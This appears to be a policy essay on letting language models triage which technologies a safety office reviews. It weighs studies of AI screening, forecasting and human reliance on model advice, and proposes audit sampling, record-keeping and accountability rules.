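MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, has let a model reject real applications. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, the model estimated each application's chance of getting through the first screening. It passed the strong applications, rejected the weak ones and left the uncertain ones to staff, who rejected 59% to 73% of them, depending on the category.

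Staff then audited 80 of the tool's decisions and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have rejected, which only takes up some of a later reviewer's time. Staff looked again at the other two, which the tool had rejected, and decided that one deserved rejection and the other would not have reached the semi-finals anyway. This is a good result for a competition, which loses little by missing an average entry, but a single bad rejection could do more harm at a safety office.

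Evidence from peer review supports letting models add items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Three AI reviewers, including one based on the now superseded GPT-5.2, raised more significant issues than the best human reviewer of each paper. The best human reviewers' points were correct 92.3% of the time, and the AI reviewers' rates were 6 to 10 percentage points lower. A panel that accepts a model's additions should therefore expect to find useful ones and to spend time discarding wrong ones.

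Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a version of separate judgements. A person and a machine each decide a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

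h × m + h² × (1 − m) + h × m × (1 − h)

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the machine are both right at first, where only the person is, and where only the machine is. With h at 0.7 and m at 0.8, the procedure's accuracy is 0.83, compared with 0.80 for the machine alone and 0.78 for a majority vote of three people. The procedure also needs only 1.4 people per case on average, while the vote needs 2.4 even if the third person votes only to break a tie.

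Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to six existing sets of decisions, on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal reoffending and forecasting. It beat the three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44% fewer human decisions. In five of the six, people's decisions were more like each other's than like the machine's, which suggests that pairing a person with a model gives more varied judgments than pairing two people.

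In all six sets, however, the machine did better on its own. Where a model is clearly more accurate than people, involving them can make the decisions worse. These results are the strongest experimental evidence here for letting a model decide alone, but they concern overall accuracy, a poor guide when hazards are rare. Also, under this procedure, nobody reviews a hazard that the person and the machine both miss. An office can reduce this risk by having the machine flag items more readily. If it flags everything, a technology avoids scrutiny only when two people clear it.

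A model that decides alone may also favour text that a model helped to write. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave high scores to 15 of 36 research proposals that people had written with AI and to 8 of 34 that people had written with each other. A human panel gave high scores to six in each group. The samples are small, so the difference in GPT-4.1's scores could be chance, but an office that relies on a model should watch for this bias in the documents developers send it.

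### How much to delegate

The best case for relying more on models is in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which argues mainly from cost. A specialised AI forecaster took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US will halve by 2040, citing 212 sources. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%. A team of human superforecasters might charge tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions consult them, on a few very important questions. At $8 a question, an office could ask ten questions about each of 1,000 technologies for $80,000.

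Agreement between three forecasters doesn't show that they are right. The post notes that there is less evidence on how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide and "truly weird" events. Its author favours a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down. When the two systems put the chance of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%, the author decided that the question was probably outside their competence, and admitted that this was "a bad look". Many of a safety office's questions are also long-term and odd, so the argument is strongest for shorter-range ones, such as how soon a product will reach the market.

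Good Judgment, the superforecasting company, wants people and AI to work together. Its post *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that AI does best on short-range questions with plenty of data, and that benchmarks leave out the work of choosing which questions to ask, as well as the teamwork and revision mentioned earlier. The point about choosing questions still holds, but part of the argument is out of date because it relied on the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench, which had disappeared by July. In the survey that the post discusses, published in February 2026, the median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

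Lorenz and Fritz see model panels as a complement to panels of human experts, mainly for organisations that can't afford experts or can't wait for them. A landmark study of five US nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years, which few organisations could pay for. An organisation can also rerun a model panel whenever new evidence arrives, or change one piece of evidence at a time to see which pieces affect the estimates. People would still supply the evidence and choose which quantities to estimate.

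Lorenz and Fritz suggest treating disagreement between different models as a sign that an estimate needs more scrutiny. On the earlier question about ice sheets and sea level in 2300, two models' answers differed by a factor of 2.6. But this check can miss cases where the models agree with each other and differ from human experts. For 2050, both models answered about 65 millimetres, while the median human expert had answered 120. An office that looked only for disagreement between models would have missed that difference.

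Fröhling and colleagues accept full automation in early exploration, where the aim is to collect as many potential risks as possible. When a regulator is preparing to act, they want people to decide which risks are plausible. This is partly because the specialists in their study saw risks that the model had missed, and partly because people who work through the risks together bring out unstated assumptions and feel more responsible for what follows. Fröhling and colleagues also warn that reading a model's suggestions can narrow people's thinking, and propose testing a process in which experts suggest the first ideas and models develop them.

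These positions concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Fröhling and colleagues discuss finding hazards, while the others discuss estimating quantities or probabilities. None of them argues that a model should discard technologies that nobody else will look at.

### What an audit can find

An office that does let a model discard technologies can check a sample of them. Suppose the model sends 50 of 1,000 technologies to review and misses 5 hazards among the other 950. The office checks 50 of the 950 at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the five is

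(900/950) × (899/949) × (898/948) × (897/947) × (896/946) ≈ 0.763

The check therefore finds at least one hazard about 24% of the time. Over four such rounds, each on a new batch with the same numbers, the chance rises to 1 − 0.763⁴, or about 66%. For a 95% chance in a single round, the office would need to check about 430 of the 950, nearly half.

Even these figures hold only if the auditor recognises every hazard in the sample. An auditor who recognises 80% of them has only a 19% chance of finding at least one.

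Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model missed nothing. Suppose the office initially thinks the model is equally likely to have missed five hazards or none. If a check then finds nothing, the office should still put the chance that the model missed five at 43%. Random audits are much better at detecting common errors. If the model had wrongly rejected a tenth of the 950, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one mistake.

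Reviewers are more likely to find a missed hazard if they focus their checks where misses are more likely. If the 150 technologies ranked just below the cut-off contained three of the five hazards, checking 50 of those technologies would find at least one hazard 71% of the time. MIT Solve's experience suggests a model's scores can guide such a search, because the uncertain applications that staff advanced had higher scores on average than those they rejected. But a model may give a very low score to a hazard unlike any in its training data, so some checks should remain random.

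An office could also plant files on known but obscure hazards among the files the model reviews. If the model missed 5 of 50 planted hazards, the office could estimate the model's sensitivity at roughly 90% without waiting for missed hazards to harm anyone. The estimate would be too high if the model recognised the hazards from its training data.

Planted hazards might also keep the auditors alert, since an auditor in the example would come across a real miss only about once in four rounds. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI system can become harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable.

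### Whether people correct a wrong model

Involving people helps only if they notice the model's mistakes. No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials correct a model's wrong ranking of hazards, but several have tested how people use a model's advice on forecasts, factual questions and proposals.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from a language model. One group's assistant followed the principles of good forecasting, while another's was instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both groups were 24 to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker model gave no forecasts. Excluding one question that produced extreme results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The models are long out of date,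 but the experiment shows that an average improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that people can tell good advice from bad.

People seem to move more than halfway towards a model's forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people gave advice from two AI systems weights of 0.65 and 0.55, and advice from a human expert a weight of 0.55, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. These estimates are imprecise. If an official thinks a harm has a 1% chance and a model's estimate is 0.1%, a weight of 0.55 would move the official to about 0.5%. In the earlier comparison of two technologies, B would still go first, whereas the model's figure would have put A first, so partial reliance can limit the damage from bad advice.

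Yes/no decisions don't allow such a compromise. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. When people saw the model's two best answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time if it was right and 61% of the time if it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. These were hard questions, but an office would ask for human help on exactly the cases where its model was unsure.

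The experiment closest to triage took place at MIT Solve, where 228 people screened 48 health projects, some with recommendations from GPT-4. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, especially when GPT-4 recommended rejecting a project. Screening with AI was better overall than screening without it. Written explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendations but did not improve their decisions further.

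The model's explanations influenced people most on subjective criteria. According to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), people followed recommendations based on these criteria 12 percentage points more often when the model gave its reasons. Experts were just as susceptible as other screeners. People who clicked around more before deciding were more likely to overrule the model when it rejected a project on factual grounds.

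*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a later paper on the same experiment, found that explanations led people to reject more projects that an expert panel would have advanced. In triage, the equivalent would be an official who reads a fluent account of why a new material is harmless and stops investigating. Explanations may be especially persuasive about severity and plausibility, which are partly matters of opinion.

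Showing people evidence without a verdict seems to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI assistance. People relied too much on the model when they saw its verdicts and confidence scores, but not when they saw search results and extracts from sources. An office could have a model collect the accident reports on a technology, but hide the model's rating until the panellists had recorded their own.

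The people matter too. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 14 three-person teams that forecast with a model's help. Some people adopted the model's answer, some used it to check their own guess, and others reasoned back and forth with it. They chose these styles themselves, so the study can't show which one an office should teach. Overruling a model more often isn't always better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, cites a study of 15 firms in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a job test's results hired worse workers on average.

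### Who answers for a miss

If a technology injures people after an office chose not to scrutinize it, someone will ask the office to explain that choice. A model can supply a reason for every decision, but the reason may be wrong even when the decision is right. In 53% of the cases where the MIT Solve tool and the staff both rejected an application, staff thought at least one of the tool's stated reasons was incorrect. Staff considered 63% of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants.

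In addition to the model's explanation, an office should therefore keep a record of the model's version, instructions and original ranking, the documents it read, and every change a person made and why. An investigator would need this record to reconstruct a decision. An office that kept only the final list could not tell whether the model had missed a hazard or an official had crossed it off.

A right to contest a ranking would need careful design, because the people most likely to use it are developers who want their technology moved down the list. People who would be harmed by a missed hazard often don't know that the technology exists or has been ranked. If only developers appealed, the appeals would remove flags over time, including some correct ones. Workers, doctors and outside scientists should also be able to ask for a technology to be added, and a named official should have to reply.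 Such a rule might have forced someone to follow up Montague Murray's 1906 evidence on asbestos.

Having an official sign the model's list doesn't make the official responsible for it in any useful sense. The review of AI in hiring argues that human oversight means little unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system. At the 89 seconds per paper mentioned earlier, reading just one abstract for each of 950 rejected technologies would take more than 23 hours, so an official who has only an afternoon can't vouch for the list.

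Responsibility is better assigned to the people who choose how much the model may decide, where to set the cut-off and how many rejections to audit. A fair inquiry would ask whether those choices were reasonable given what the office knew, since even a good system will miss some hazards. It should treat officials alike whether they followed the model or overruled it. If mistakes can damage officials' careers only when they overruled the model, they will learn to agree with it.

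### The cost of doing nothing

An office that can review only 20 of 1,000 technologies will leave 980 unexamined, whether or not it uses a model to choose them. If it refuses to use a model and has no other method, it will probably choose the 20 based on complaints, headlines and personal contacts.

The right comparison therefore depends on what the office does now. If a model removes items before a capable panel reads them, the office could miss hazards that the panel would have caught. An office without a panel risks much less by using a model. In the earlier example, reviewing 20 items chosen at random would catch 0.2 of the 10 hazards on average, while reviewing 20 of the items flagged by the model would catch 1.5. Even a considerably worse model could do better than random selection.

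The main danger for an office with no panel is that other people stop looking for hazards. Suppose that unions, journalists and scientists would find 30% of the hazards the office doesn't examine. Together, they and the office would find about 3.1 of the 10 hazards if the office chose its reviews at random, and about 4 if it used the model. If these groups took the lack of a flag from the model as a sign of safety and found only 19%, the total would fall back to 3.1, the same as with random reviews. An office can easily reduce this risk by publishing a list of the technologies it passed over, each labelled "not examined".
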